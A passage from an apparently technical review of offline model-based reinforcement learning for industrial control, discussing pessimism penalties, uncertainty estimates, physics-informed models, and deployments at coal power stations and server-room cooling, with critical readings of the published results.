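where R_max is the largest possible reward and T is the number of steps before the best policy first does something unknown. With the same numbers as before, the limit is about 2 if this happens after 460 steps but 181 if it happens after ten, and the difference between the best and worst possible runs is only 200. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no offline algorithm can do much better. Where the most profitable setting lies just outside the range that a cautious expert used, T is small, and the theory promises almost nothing about how close the new policy will come to the best one.

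### DeepThermal in coal-fired power stations

The most detailed industrial example of pessimism comes from coal-fired power stations. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learned from operators' logs and has been put into use at four large power plants in China. In each generating unit, mills grind coal to powder, and fans blow the powder and air into a burner at 20 to 48 points. The valves at these points must be set precisely so that a large fireball forms in the middle and the coal burns completely. The heat makes steam for a turbine. Most such plants are only partly automated and rely heavily on their operators' experience.

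Zhan, Xu and colleagues used one to two years of logs and left out older data because the equipment had changed and deteriorated. They started with more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls, and merged sensors that measured similar things and controls that worked together. This left 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions, depending on the plant. Each data set had one to two million records, one every 20 to 30 seconds.

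The dynamics model is a recurrent network with three LSTM blocks, for grinding, burning and steam. The grinding block also receives outside conditions such as the air temperature and the coal's chemical properties. Its memory feeds into the burning block, whose memory feeds into the steam block, so effects pass through the model in the same order as through the plant. During training, the network's own predictions increasingly replaced measured values as inputs, and small random disturbances to the inputs made it more robust.

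Its mean absolute error was about a sixteenth of an ordinary stacked LSTM's. The published root-mean-square errors are smaller than the mean absolute errors, which is mathematically impossible, so they must be mislabelled. They would make sense as mean squared errors.

The reinforcement-learning algorithm, MORE, starts short rollouts from logged states and puts each simulated transition through two checks.

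The first is a sensitivity filter. MORE adds small random changes to the state and action several times and discards the transition if the model's prediction varies too much. This removes predictions that depend on tiny details of the input, but it can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. A model that wrongly predicts that a valve has no effect would pass, because its predictions hardly change when the valve does.

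The second check estimates how common the state-action pair is in the logs. For this, MORE uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the logged data and gives an approximate density p for any new pair. The threshold l_p is a percentile of the densities in the log. If p is above the threshold, the simulated reward stays as it is. Otherwise MORE reduces it to

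r / (1 + κ(l_p − p)),

where κ sets the strength of the penalty (and has nothing to do with MOReL's κ). If κ(l_p − p) is 1, the reward is halved, and action B from the earlier example drops from 14 to 7, below A's 10. The formula needs rewards to be positive, as they are in DeepThermal, since dividing a negative reward would make it look better.

The reward gives a weight of 0.8 to combustion efficiency and 0.2 to the reduction in nitrogen oxides. Safety limits on load, internal pressure and temperature enter separately, as costs. MORE learns one value function for reward, Q_r, and another for expected future cost, Q_c, and trains the policy to maximise

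Q_r(s, a) − ν(Q_c(s, a) − l),

where l is the permitted cost. The multiplier ν works like a price. It rises while the expected cost is above l and falls, though never below zero, while the cost is below it. To avoid optimism about rewards, MORE trains two versions of Q_r and uses the lower one. It doesn't do this for Q_c, because the lower estimate of a cost would be the optimistic one.

This constraint limits only the average cost. The density penalty also reduces only the reward, so if the model underestimates the cost of an unfamiliar action, training uses that underestimate unchanged.

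### The plant tests

Zhan, Xu and colleagues report tests at three loads at the Nanning power station, each lasting 1 to 1.5 hours. Operators adjusted the controls as the policy recommended. Within about an hour, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52% at 270 megawatts, 0.31% at 290 and 0.48% at 310. Nitrogen oxide levels stayed fairly stable. The carbon left in the ash, the oxygen in the flue gas and the exhaust temperature all fell, which fits with more complete combustion. These gains are valuable if they last, since Zhan, Xu and colleagues estimate that a 0.5% improvement in a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

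The tests show that a policy trained partly in a learned model can give usable advice on a large and dangerous plant. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the benefit, because each one compares the plant before and after the advice began, without a similar period under the operators' usual control. The coal or the weather could have changed during the hour, or the operators may have paid closer attention than usual.

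The published gains are also the largest increases over the starting value, so random variation alone would usually produce some gain. If an hour contained ten independent readings and nothing had improved, the highest would on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the start.

Since operators carried out every change, the tests don't show how safe the policy would be by itself. Zhan, Xu and colleagues give no figures on how often operators overruled the advice or how often the plant came close to a limit.

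### What pessimism added on benchmarks

Zhan, Xu and colleagues also compared MORE with other methods on standard data sets from simulated robots. The "medium" data come from a single half-trained policy. The "mixed" data contain everything that a policy did while it was learning, so they are more varied. The table shows total rewards for a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker:

| Data | Average in the log | Behaviour cloning | MBPO (no penalty) | MOPO | MORE |
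|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,022 | 924 | 140 | 892 | 1,264 |
| Walker, medium | 498 | 303 | 583 | 817 | 3,649 |
| Hopper, mixed | 470 | 364 | 1,601 | 2,177 | 2,100 |
| Walker, mixed | 358 | 519 | 1,019 | 1,791 | 1,947 |

On the narrow hopper data, MBPO, which trains in the model without a penalty, produced a policy that earned a seventh of the reward in the log, even though it uses short rollouts. On the mixed hopper data, it earned more than three times the log's average. An expert controller's logs are usually more like the narrow data, so training in a model without pessimism is a serious risk.

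MOPO's penalty avoided most of the loss on the narrow hopper data, but the policy still scored below the log's average. Yu and colleagues suspect that it is harder to learn a model that generalises when the logged actions vary so little. MORE did better, but BCQ, a model-free method that stays close to the logged actions, scored 1,752 on the same data.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) lists six newer pessimistic methods that score between 103 and 111 on the medium hopper data, where 100 is expert level. Model-based methods can therefore work with narrow data, at least on a simulated robot with a million recorded steps.

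### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

All of these methods need a reliable sign that the model may be wrong. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), the model's errors outside the data are typically highly correlated with the uncertainty from a lack of data. Recent tests only partly support this.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the published model from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which uses a penalty like MOPO's to train policies for real robots from logged data. The model is an ensemble of five predictors for a four-legged robot. Disagreement among the predictors ranked the model's errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100-step rollouts (1 is perfect).

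However, the estimated uncertainties were far too small. If they were accurate, about 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation, but only 16% did after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. The standard deviations would have to be multiplied by 6.6 for one step and by 31 for 100 steps to correct this. A larger λ can compensate for a constant factor, but not for one that grows with the length of the rollout.

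Part of the problem was that the five predictors shared 89% of their parameters. They also all received the ensemble's average prediction as input for the next step, which kept their predictions close together. Letting each predictor continue from its own predictions raised the figure from 4.6% to 33%. In Singh's own models, fully separate networks did better than shared ones but were still overconfident.

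Singh used recordings of one robot with one gait and didn't train a policy. The good ranking therefore applies to behaviour similar to those recordings, and it may not hold for the unfamiliar actions a new policy would try.

The models in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. The tank operators in the previous section reacted to a disturbance that no sensor recorded, so networks fitted to their log would all tend to learn the wrong sign for the heater's effect. A density filter wouldn't help either, because the misleading state-action pairs are common in the log.

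Even an accurate measure of the model's uncertainty may be a poor measure of danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) simulated a robot that had to cross an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using an MPC controller that planned its path with a learned model. Without a penalty, the robot collided in 26% of runs. Penalising disagreement between the ensemble's predictions raised the collision rate to 30% with a weight of 1 and 34% with a weight of 5.

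According to Wang, the penalty pushed the robot towards places where its movement was predictable, and some of these were close to obstacles. The model's uncertainty correlated only weakly with how close a collision was (about 0.11). With the same model and planner, penalising a small predicted distance to the nearest obstacle reduced collisions to 1%.

The collision rate rose from 26% to 34%, or 16 extra collisions in 200 runs. The increase could be partly chance, but the penalty clearly didn't make the robot safer. Wang restricts the conclusion to systems with hidden variables and abrupt limits, and many plants have both. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better where the state is fully visible and the dynamics are smooth.

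A plant engineer should therefore penalise predicted closeness to a limit separately from the model's uncertainty, as DeepThermal's cost constraint partly does. Wang also trained a network on past collisions to recognise new ones, which reduced the collision rate to 14%. This would be hard to do on a well-run plant, whose log contains few failures to learn from.

### How much pessimism is too much?

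If λ is large enough, the penalty outweighs any predicted gain from an unfamiliar action, and the policy goes back to copying the expert. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two options. The log contains only the first, which gives a reward half the time. With a strong penalty, the policy always chooses the first, even if the second would give a reward every time.

NEUBAY doesn't penalize the policy for uncertainty. It trains an ensemble of 100 models and a policy with a memory. Each rollout uses one of the models, so the policy learns to infer from its recent experience which model fits best and to act accordingly. A rollout ends when the uncertainty exceeds the highest value found in the log. A value function then estimates the rest of the reward, so the policy isn't penalized for the early stop.

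Most current methods keep rollouts short, but NEUBAY's commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues shortened them with a stricter cut-off, the average score on 12 data sets fell from 80 to 23 because the value function became far too optimistic. Short rollouts are therefore not safe by themselves and seem to need a penalty or a similar restraint.

Ni and colleagues also added penalties of different strengths to NEUBAY. The second group of data sets in the table comes from more predictable policies with narrower coverage, which makes it more like a plant's log:

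| Penalty weight | Average on 12 standard data sets | Average on 9 narrower data sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

Strong penalties clearly reduced the average score, but in some cases the method failed without pessimism and succeeded with it. On the medium hopper data, for example, adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The best pessimistic method also scored 73 on the narrower data sets, compared with NEUBAY's 65. Across all their experiments, Ni and colleagues found NEUBAY among the best methods on only 3 of 15 data sets with narrow coverage and medium quality. These results favour moderate pessimism for most plants.

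Another drawback of NEUBAY for a plant is that it experiments on the real system. In the example with two options, it tries the second to learn whether it is better. This loses a little reward in the simulation, but on a boiler it would be the trial and error that the model was meant to replace.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) avoids the penalty in another way. Its model takes a sequence of ten actions and predicts the state ten steps later, so a 100-step rollout needs only ten predictions and errors have fewer chances to build up. A behaviour-cloning network proposes 32 action sequences, and a value function picks the best. Every proposal resembles the logged behaviour, so the policy has little opportunity to exploit the model's errors.

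On a long simulated puzzle with 100 million recorded transitions, this method succeeded 99% of the time and MOPO never did. In a very large maze with a simulated humanoid robot, however, every model-based method scored zero, while the best model-free method succeeded 82% of the time. Park and colleagues attribute the zero scores to the abrupt changes when feet touch the ground, which are hard to model.

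The approach would probably suit logs from several operators with different habits, because the value function could choose among their actions. It would help little with logs from a single PID loop, since all 32 proposals would be almost the same.

The method in *Beyond Penalization* (2026) applies pessimism selectively, using a dynamics model to help decide which unfamiliar actions to discourage. The method did consistently worse with models from an early stage of training, and on one data set a poor model could be worse than no model.

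The right amount of pessimism thus depends on the model's quality, which is hard to judge from a log. Zhan, Xu and colleagues found that MORE needed stricter filters on narrow data than on mixed data, but they learned this by testing each policy on the simulated robot. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each data set by the policy's score in the true environment, which they describe as common practice. Published scores therefore show how well a method performs after someone has tuned its settings by trial and error. An engineer who has only the plant's logs has to choose the penalty without such tests, and would do better to start with a strong penalty and accept a policy close to the expert's.

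## Can physical knowledge make up for narrow data?

When the logs are too uniform to show what an action does, engineers can sometimes supply the missing information from physics. The heated tank in the fourth section is a simple case. Because its controller was steady, the log yields only one usable equation, a − 0.4b = 0.7, where a is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step without control and b is the effect of one unit of heating. Suppose an engineer calculates from the tank's insulation that a lies between 0.88 and 0.92. Then b must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, close to its true value of 0.5. But if the calculation is wrong and gives 0.95, the estimate of b will be 0.625, and the engineer will not be able to detect the mistake from the log.

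Vaguer knowledge is easier to get but helps less. Suppose we know only that the heater warms the tank (b is positive) and that a deviation shrinks by itself (a is below 1). Together with the log, this limits b to values between 0 and 0.75, which excludes the model with the wrong sign but not a model with b = 0.1 and a = 0.74. The best gain for that model is 7.4, which on the real tank would turn each deviation into one of the opposite sign and nearly three times the size.

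### What engineers know before they see the data

On a large plant, the most useful knowledge is often which machine affects which sensor. For their model of a Google server floor, Lazic and colleagues assumed that each reading depends directly only on nearby equipment. For example, the temperature of the air leaving a cooling unit depends on five past values each of that temperature, the entering air temperature, the fan speed and the valve opening, plus the latest water temperature, all at the same unit, so the equation has 21 coefficients. A floor with 50 units would need 1,050 coefficients in total, compared with 52,500 if every unit could affect every other.

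Because the floor has a regular layout, Lazic and colleagues also gave similar units the same coefficients. This leaves only 21 coefficients to fit, and each moment in the log provides 50 examples for fitting them instead of one. Sharing also helps when a valve has hardly moved, because the shared coefficients can be learned from other valves that did move. It assumes that the floor behaves the same way if one moves along by a unit, which is a spatial symmetry. Robotics research has mostly relied on spatial symmetries, according to *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

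Conservation laws can give the size of an effect under conditions missing from the data. Air passing through a server rack carries away the servers' heat, so its temperature rises by the power divided by the product of the airflow and the air's heat capacity per cubic metre. A 10-kilowatt rack with one cubic metre of air per second warms the air by about 8°C. With half the airflow, the rise is about 17°C, even if the fans have never run that slowly. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes air-side models based on thermodynamics and the affinity laws, which relate a fan's speed to its airflow and power. The heat-balance equation that Wang and colleagues fitted to their simulated data centre's logs was a simple model of this kind, and it greatly reduced overheating.

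A sign constraint is weaker but easier to justify. *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021) requires that

∂Tₖ/∂Pⱼ > 0 for every earlier step j,

where T is a room's predicted temperature and P the heating power, with cooling counted as negative. More heating must therefore always raise every later prediction. The model meets this requirement by design. One part predicts how the temperature would develop without heating or heat losses, and a separate part with the correct signs adds their effects.

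A follow-up paper, *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022), shows how a network can go wrong without such a design. It tested models of a three-zone building with the heating off in two zones and the third heated, cooled or neither. An LSTM and a physics-informed neural network, which learns physical equations as part of its training, fitted the data well but predicted almost the same temperatures in all three cases. According to the paper, they had probably learned how the building behaves under its usual controller, in which case the weather alone is enough to predict the temperature. Adding physics to a model's training is therefore not always enough to make it respond correctly to actions.

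Another option is to build a simulator for conditions the plant has never operated in. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training policies on historical data supplemented by a simulator. For the Chinese data centre described in the first section, Zhan and colleagues built physical knowledge into a learned model instead of using a simulator, because simulators of server rooms need laborious calibration and still differ from the real rooms.

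### The thermal model

The logs were narrow in the way the fourth section describes. PID loops had run the cooling units throughout, and operators seldom changed the temperature setpoints, so the fan speeds and valve openings stayed within small ranges. Room A, introduced in the first section, had 11 units. Room B had 10, with about 140,000 transitions logged over 15 months.

The model starts from a graph, a network of points and connections. Each cooling unit is a point that holds its readings, fan speed and valve opening, and each aisle sensor is another point. Zhan and colleagues connected sensors to their neighbours and to the cooling units nearby. A graph neural network then updates the numbers h at each point i by combining them with those of connected points:

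hᵢ ← φ(W Σⱼ cᵢⱼhⱼ), summed over i and its neighbours.

The weights W are the same everywhere, the c's depend on the connections, and φ is a nonlinear function. Two such updates let information travel across two connections. A small additional network brings in the server power and incoming water temperature. The result is a *latent representation*, a set of learned numbers z_s for the state and z_a for the action, from which a decoder can reconstruct the original values.

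Two further networks predict how the latent state changes. The forward network f starts from the present state, and the reverse network g starts from the next state and works backwards:

f(z_s, z_a) ≈ z_s′ − z_s,
g(z_s′, z_a) ≈ z_s − z_s′.

If both are right, a step forward followed by a step back should return to the starting point. Training penalises any difference through the time-symmetry loss,

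ℓ_sym = ‖f(z_s, z_a) + g(z_s + f(z_s, z_a), z_a)‖².

For example, if f predicts that one latent number rises by 2 and g, starting from the new value, predicts a fall of 1.5, the loss is 0.25. Other loss terms train the decoder to reproduce the logged values and both networks to match the logged changes.

### How the policy uses the model

As the first section mentioned, Zhan and colleagues didn't train their policy on rollouts. They learned a value function Q(z_s, z_a) from the log and then trained the policy π to maximise

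λQ(z_s, z_π) − ‖π(s) − a‖² − ℓ_sym(z_s, z_π),

where a is the action in the log and z_π is the latent form of the policy's own action. The second term keeps the policy close to what the PID loops did. The factor λ is a constant α divided by the average size of Q, and Zhan and colleagues tried values of α from 2.5 to 10.

Fan speeds and valve openings run from 0 to 1 in this formula. With α = 2.5, an action whose value is higher by 1% of the average gains 0.025, which is enough to justify the policy moving one fan about 16 percentage points from its logged speed if the symmetry loss stays the same. With α = 10, the same 1% difference would justify about 32 points.

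The last term discourages actions for which the forward and reverse networks don't undo each other. It works rather like the ensemble penalties in the previous section, because two networks fitted to the same log are more likely to disagree about unfamiliar actions. It also has the same weakness, since the two networks can agree on a wrong prediction.

This design avoids the build-up of errors over long rollouts because the policy considers only one new action at a time, in a state that really occurred. It still needs informative data, because the value function has to learn from the log which actions lead to better results.

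Before connecting a policy to the cooling units, Zhan and colleagues evaluated it on logged data and inspected the actions it proposed. In operation, the system computes new settings every five minutes and applies the average of the five most recent sets, which limits the effect of a single odd output.

### A year of tests in two server rooms

The tests ran from January to December 2024 in rooms that serve a large video-sharing website. The data centre's operator first allowed the policy to control only four units in each room, while PID loops ran the rest. After good results, the operator allowed six and finally all of them. The table shows the energy used by the cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by the servers:

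| Control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PID, two daytime sessions in May | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
| Policy on 4 units, three daytime sessions in May | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| Policy on 6 units, six days in September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Policy on all units, one to two days in autumn | 3.40% | 4.85% |

These are improvements of 14–21% over PID control. The policy mostly ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly further. It also responded to changes that the PID loops barely reacted to. For example, when the load on one rack dropped sharply and then recovered, a PID-controlled unit kept its fan speed constant, while a unit under the learned policy adjusted promptly.

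The 14–21% energy saving reported by Zhan and colleagues covers only the air-cooling units inside the rooms, not the chillers and pumps that supply them. With all units under the policy, the saving equalled about 1% of the servers' electricity use. Zhan and colleagues describe the result as a saving in the data centre's cooling system, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites it simply as 14–21% energy savings.

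Opening the valves further could also have shifted some of the load to the water system. Zhan and colleagues compared adjacent days before and after the policy took over, and found that the water temperature and pump frequency stayed stable. This is reassuring, but a small extra demand from one room would be hard to see if many other rooms share the water supply.

The policy and the PID loops never controlled the same room under identical conditions. The largest reported savings come from comparing a policy running in October or November with PID sessions in May, so differences in water temperature could account for part of them. Other comparisons are closer in time. The policy ran four units in Room B for 14 days in June, and PID control followed for 14 days in July. Cooling took less energy under the policy at every level of server load. Cooling energy also fell clearly between adjacent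 days in autumn when the policy took over. The saving is therefore very probably real, but its size is less certain than the narrow range suggests.

In more than 2,000 hours of operation, the policy never let the cold aisles exceed their limits. The PID loops also kept them below 25°C in the 14-day comparison, so the policy only matched their safety there. If violations happened at random, zero in 2,000 hours is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every four weeks. The tests of full control in the table lasted only 24 hours in Room A and about 55 hours in Room B. In the earlier tests, several PID-controlled units were still running and could have compensated for the policy's mistakes.

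### The test room

Zhan and colleagues couldn't try competing algorithms in the production rooms because overheating there was unacceptable, so they built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, and set a stricter limit of 22°C. They compared their method with the unit's PID controller, the kind of MPC that Google had used, and four reinforcement-learning algorithms trained on the same logs. Each method ran the unit for six hours at each of three server loads.

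Two of these algorithms, CCA and CQL, saved energy but let the cold aisle overheat. CCA was designed for online learning and has no protection against overestimating unfamiliar actions. CQL has such protection because it lowers the values of actions outside the data, but this pessimism about rewards was not enough to prevent overheating. Zhan and colleagues' own method had no violations. They report that it was the most efficient at every load, but CCA and CQL used less energy, so the claim can hold only among methods that stayed within the temperature limit.

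The test room provides poor evidence about whether structure can make up for narrow data. Its logs covered 61 days of deliberately varied loads and control settings, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that these logs were broader than the production logs. The controller also chose only one setting there, compared with 22 in Room A.

Zhan and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. On the narrow logs from Room B, removing either the graph or the symmetry loss made the model's predictions worse, especially over several steps. But this test measured prediction error, which can be low even when a model is wrong about the effects of actions. The experiment in the test room measured control, though with the broader data, and a policy trained without the symmetry loss used clearly more energy at both low and high server load.

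The six-hour runs also varied for no obvious reason. In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues multiplied the overheating penalty by five and by ten. A stronger penalty should increase energy use, yet at high load the tenfold penalty gave the lowest energy ratio (26.1%, compared with 26.9% for the standard penalty and 27.5% for the fivefold one). Differences of around 5% between single runs are therefore weak evidence.

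### Heat doesn't flow backwards

The symmetry loss seems to rest on a mistake. Zhan and colleagues justify it by saying that the laws of physics stay the same if time runs backwards. This describes a frictionless pendulum well, but hot and cold air that have mixed don't separate again on their own.

Their answer is in the definition. They call the loss an "adapted version" of time symmetry, and it requires much less than the physical principle. True symmetry would require the same law to govern both directions. The loss lets f and g be different networks, and only asks that one undo the other. A cooling tank can satisfy this. If x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u, then

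f(x, u) = −0.1x + 0.5u,
g(x′, u) = 0.11x′ − 0.56u (rounded).

When a tank is one degree too warm and the heating does not change, the forward model predicts that the temperature will fall by 0.1 degrees. Starting from 0.9 degrees too warm, the reverse model predicts a rise of 0.1 degrees. The symmetry loss is zero, although a real tank would not warm up again without a change in heating.

The loss assumes that the next state and the action are enough to work out the previous state. This is reasonable if conditions change little in one step, but unrealistic if the effect of the starting state fades quickly. If the coefficient on the previous state were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the reverse calculation would multiply a sensor error by ten.

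Methods that assume true reversibility are riskier. *An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes adding reversed copies of recorded transitions to the training data. This sped up learning in time-symmetric systems but could harm performance where friction or contact broke the symmetry. For the tank, a reversed record of cooling would teach the model that a warm tank gets warmer by itself.

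The weaker assumption is safer but adds less information. Any model of the tank in which *a* isn't zero has a perfect reverse model, including the one where the heater cools the water. The symmetry loss is zero for all of them, so it can't help choose between them. It may still improve a large network by discouraging erratic predictions, which would explain the better results in the tests. Zhan and colleagues say they wrote the latent dynamics as a differential equation to encourage simple models that don't overfit.

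The graph has a similar limit. It specifies which units can affect a sensor, but not by how much or in which direction. If no valve in the room had ever moved, the model could not learn a valve's effect from the data, even with shared weights. A sign constraint or a heat balance could fill this gap, but the effect would then come from an assumption that a blocked duct or a leak between aisles could make false.

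*Sample Efficient Offline RL via T-Symmetry Enforced Latent State-Stitching* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from the same group, relies even more on learned structure. It keeps the symmetry but drops the term that holds the policy close to logged actions. The policy chooses a desirable next state, and an inverse model works out the action that leads there. The paper reports much better results than existing methods on small data sets, including in an industrial test environment. But the inverse model could fail completely on logs from a fixed controller. In the tank's log, the action is always −0.4x, so a model trained to infer the action could output the controller's action whatever next state the policy chooses.

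### Why Google came to a different conclusion

Google's engineers had similar logs but considered them too poor to train on. They had already built into their model the assumptions that sensors depend on nearby units and that similar units behave alike, so those assumptions don't explain why the Chinese project succeeded with PID logs.

The amount of history may be part of the explanation. Google's comparison used one week of logs, whereas Zhan and colleagues had 15 to 20 months. A week might contain no setpoint changes. Over 20 months, even rare changes accumulate, and the logs also cover different seasons, maintenance and growing server loads. Some of these provide excitation, because they vary the actions for reasons unrelated to the room's current temperature.

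The two projects also used their models differently. Google's MPC controller chose whatever actions scored best in the model, within fixed limits, so an error in a valve's predicted effect directly affected its decisions. Zhan and colleagues penalized their policy for every departure from the logged actions. Their policy also had an easier task, because the Chinese rooms only had to stay below a limit, and their cold aisles were well below it, while Google wanted to hold temperature and air pressure close to their setpoints.

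Finally, the projects made different comparisons, so their findings could both be true of the same server room. Google found that a model trained on PID logs was worse than one trained on deliberate exploration, but never compared it directly with the PID loops. Zhan and colleagues, who didn't try exploration, found that a policy trained on PID logs was better than the PID loops.

The Chinese result may also have required less knowledge of unfamiliar conditions than it seems. The reward calculates a fan's energy use directly from its speed, so the policy didn't have to learn from the log that slower fans save energy, only how far it could slow them before the room got too warm. By the cube law, slowing a fan by 5–8% cuts its power by 14–21%. If the fans account for nearly all of the cooling units' electricity, the whole saving could have come from settings close to those the PID loops had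 already used.

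## What if the expert is mediocre?

The PID loops in the Chinese server rooms kept the aisles cool and only wasted some energy, so Zhan and colleagues lost little by keeping their policy close to the logged actions. If the loops had performed badly, this constraint would have kept the new policy close to bad decisions. An expert controller may make poor decisions or vary its actions too little, and these two faults affect learning differently.

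The heated tank from the fourth section shows the difference. Its temperature follows x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1°C, and the best gain is 1.8. A good expert uses u = −1.8x, and a poor one uses u = −0.1x, which is far too weak. Either expert can follow its rule exactly or add to u a random change v with half the standard deviation of the noise.

| Expert controller | Typical deviation under a clone | Standard error of the heater's effect after 1,000 steps |
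|---|---|---|
| Good, uniform: u = −1.8x | 1.0°C | unlimited |
| Good, varied: u = −1.8x + v | 1.0°C | 0.06 |
| Poor, uniform: u = −0.1x | 1.9°C | unlimited |
| Poor, varied: u = −0.1x + v | 1.9°C | 0.06 |

Behaviour cloning reproduces the average action in each state, so a clone copies the expert's gain and averages out the random changes. A dynamics model needs those random changes, whatever the expert's gain. An engineer would estimate the best gain to within about 0.2 from the poor but varied log, which is enough to bring the typical deviation down to 1.01°C. The excellent but uniform log is consistent with any heater strength, even one that would mean the heater cools the tank. Nobody would need to replace the excellent controller, but its log would be useless for predicting what would happen under a different one.

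Random actions work this well because the tank is simple. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) notes that random data supposedly cover the most states and actions but still don't guarantee deep exploration. For example, random valve settings would almost never complete the start-up of a power station, so the log would contain almost no data on running at full load.

### Joining the good parts of different runs

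A policy can also beat every run in the log by combining parts of different runs. Suppose operator A brings a boiler to 60% load in two hours and takes five more to reach full load, while operator B takes four hours for the first stage and two for the second. Their start-ups take seven and six hours, but a policy that copies A's first stage and B's second would take four.

Researchers call this *stitching*. A dynamics model makes it possible because it predicts what happens next from the current state, regardless of which operator produced that state. But the two runs must pass through a common state. If A's fast heating leaves the boiler's metal much hotter at 60% load than B's slow heating does, nobody has tried B's second stage from there.

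The formal version of this condition is *single-policy coverage*. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy π spends in state s taking action a, and μ(s, a) the share of the log with that state and action. Then

C_π = max over s, a of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

The log covers π if C_π is finite. In the example, one start-up by each operator gives 13 hours of data. Each hour of the four-hour policy makes up a quarter of the policy's time and a thirteenth of the log, so C_π is 13/4, or 3.25. If A had carried out only one start-up in 100, C_π would be about 150. For pessimistic methods, the typical bound on the shortfall from π grows with √(C_π/N), where N is the number of transitions. The log with fewer of A's start-ups would therefore need about 46 times as much data for the same guarantee.

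The formula depends on whether the log contains the decisions of one good policy, not on the expert's average performance. Abbeel and Ng make the same point in their footnote about bad demonstrations. Without pessimism, the log would have to cover every policy that the algorithm might wrongly rate as good.

If a controller always takes the same action in the same state, C_π is 1 for its own policy and infinite for any policy that acts differently in a state that policy visits. Coverage alone therefore can't guarantee any improvement over the controller. A guarantee also requires assuming some regularity, such as the tank's linear response, which lets engineers use data from two gains to predict the effect of every other gain.

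### Changing only the well-recorded decisions

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche and colleagues published in 2017, applies this idea to each decision separately. The algorithm counts how often the log contains each action in each state. If the count reaches a threshold, SPIBB uses the estimated value of that action. Otherwise it keeps the expert's probability of choosing it.

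Suppose a scheduling system was in a certain state 1,000 times and chose job A 600 times, job B 300 times and job C 100 times. If the threshold is 200 observations, the log has too little data on C, so SPIBB keeps C's probability at 10%. It gives the other 90% to whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value. If that is B, the new policy chooses B 90% of the time and C 10%.

SPIBB guarantees that the new policy will, with high probability, do at most slightly worse than the expert. The permitted shortfall is inversely proportional to the square root of the threshold, so quadrupling the threshold halves the shortfall, but fewer decisions then qualify for a change. Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2022) point out in *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SPIBB works with discrete actions and needs the expert's policy as an input. That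 suits a written scheduling rule better than a valve or a crew of operators. If the expert always makes the same choice in a given situation, SPIBB returns the expert's policy unchanged.

*Safe Optimization of Steel Manufacturing with Reinforcement Learning* (Kosiorek, 2020) tested such algorithms on a simulated steel plant that schedules its tasks by hand-written heuristics. They needed fewer samples than methods that explore. The results were most promising when the baseline policy was highly random, because the algorithm then had more information about the plant. Kosiorek also tried a factored version, which uses the problem's structure to handle its many states, but it required too much computation. The study supports the method's basic logic. However, a real steel plant is unlikely to schedule its work at random, and the more orderly its heuristics are, the less SPIBB can change them.

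A softer compromise is to train on a weighted sum of imitation and reward. In *Offline reinforcement learning for job-shop scheduling problems* (2024), equal weights gave the best median result for every training set size, from 100 to 1,000 problems.

### Bad, mediocre and optimised experts

The most systematic experiments on expert quality use the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator that Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) built at Siemens because academic groups rarely have access to real plant data. *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* describes its three continuous controls, delayed effects, hidden variables, state-dependent noise and two conflicting objectives. The simulator doesn't copy any particular machine.

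Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020), in *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created logs of 100,000 steps with three controllers. The bad one deliberately steers towards a point with terrible rewards. The mediocre one holds the controls at a reasonable fixed point, as an operator might instruct an automatic controller to do. The optimised one adjusts the controls to the load and to past readings. Random actions replaced the controller's own in 0% to 80% of steps, depending on the log, and another log contained only random actions.

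MOOSE trains a policy on rollouts in an ensemble of dynamics models and penalises state-action pairs unlike those in the log. The scores below come from the 2022 comparison, where zero would be perfect. Each score is the tenth percentile of the policies from the end of training, because an engineer without a simulator couldn't pick out the best policy.

| Share of random actions | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
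|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad expert | −311 | −128 | −110 | −93 | −71 |
| Mediocre expert | −83 | −77 | −75 | −71 | −70 |
| Optimised expert | −60 | −60 | −61 | −62 | −63 |

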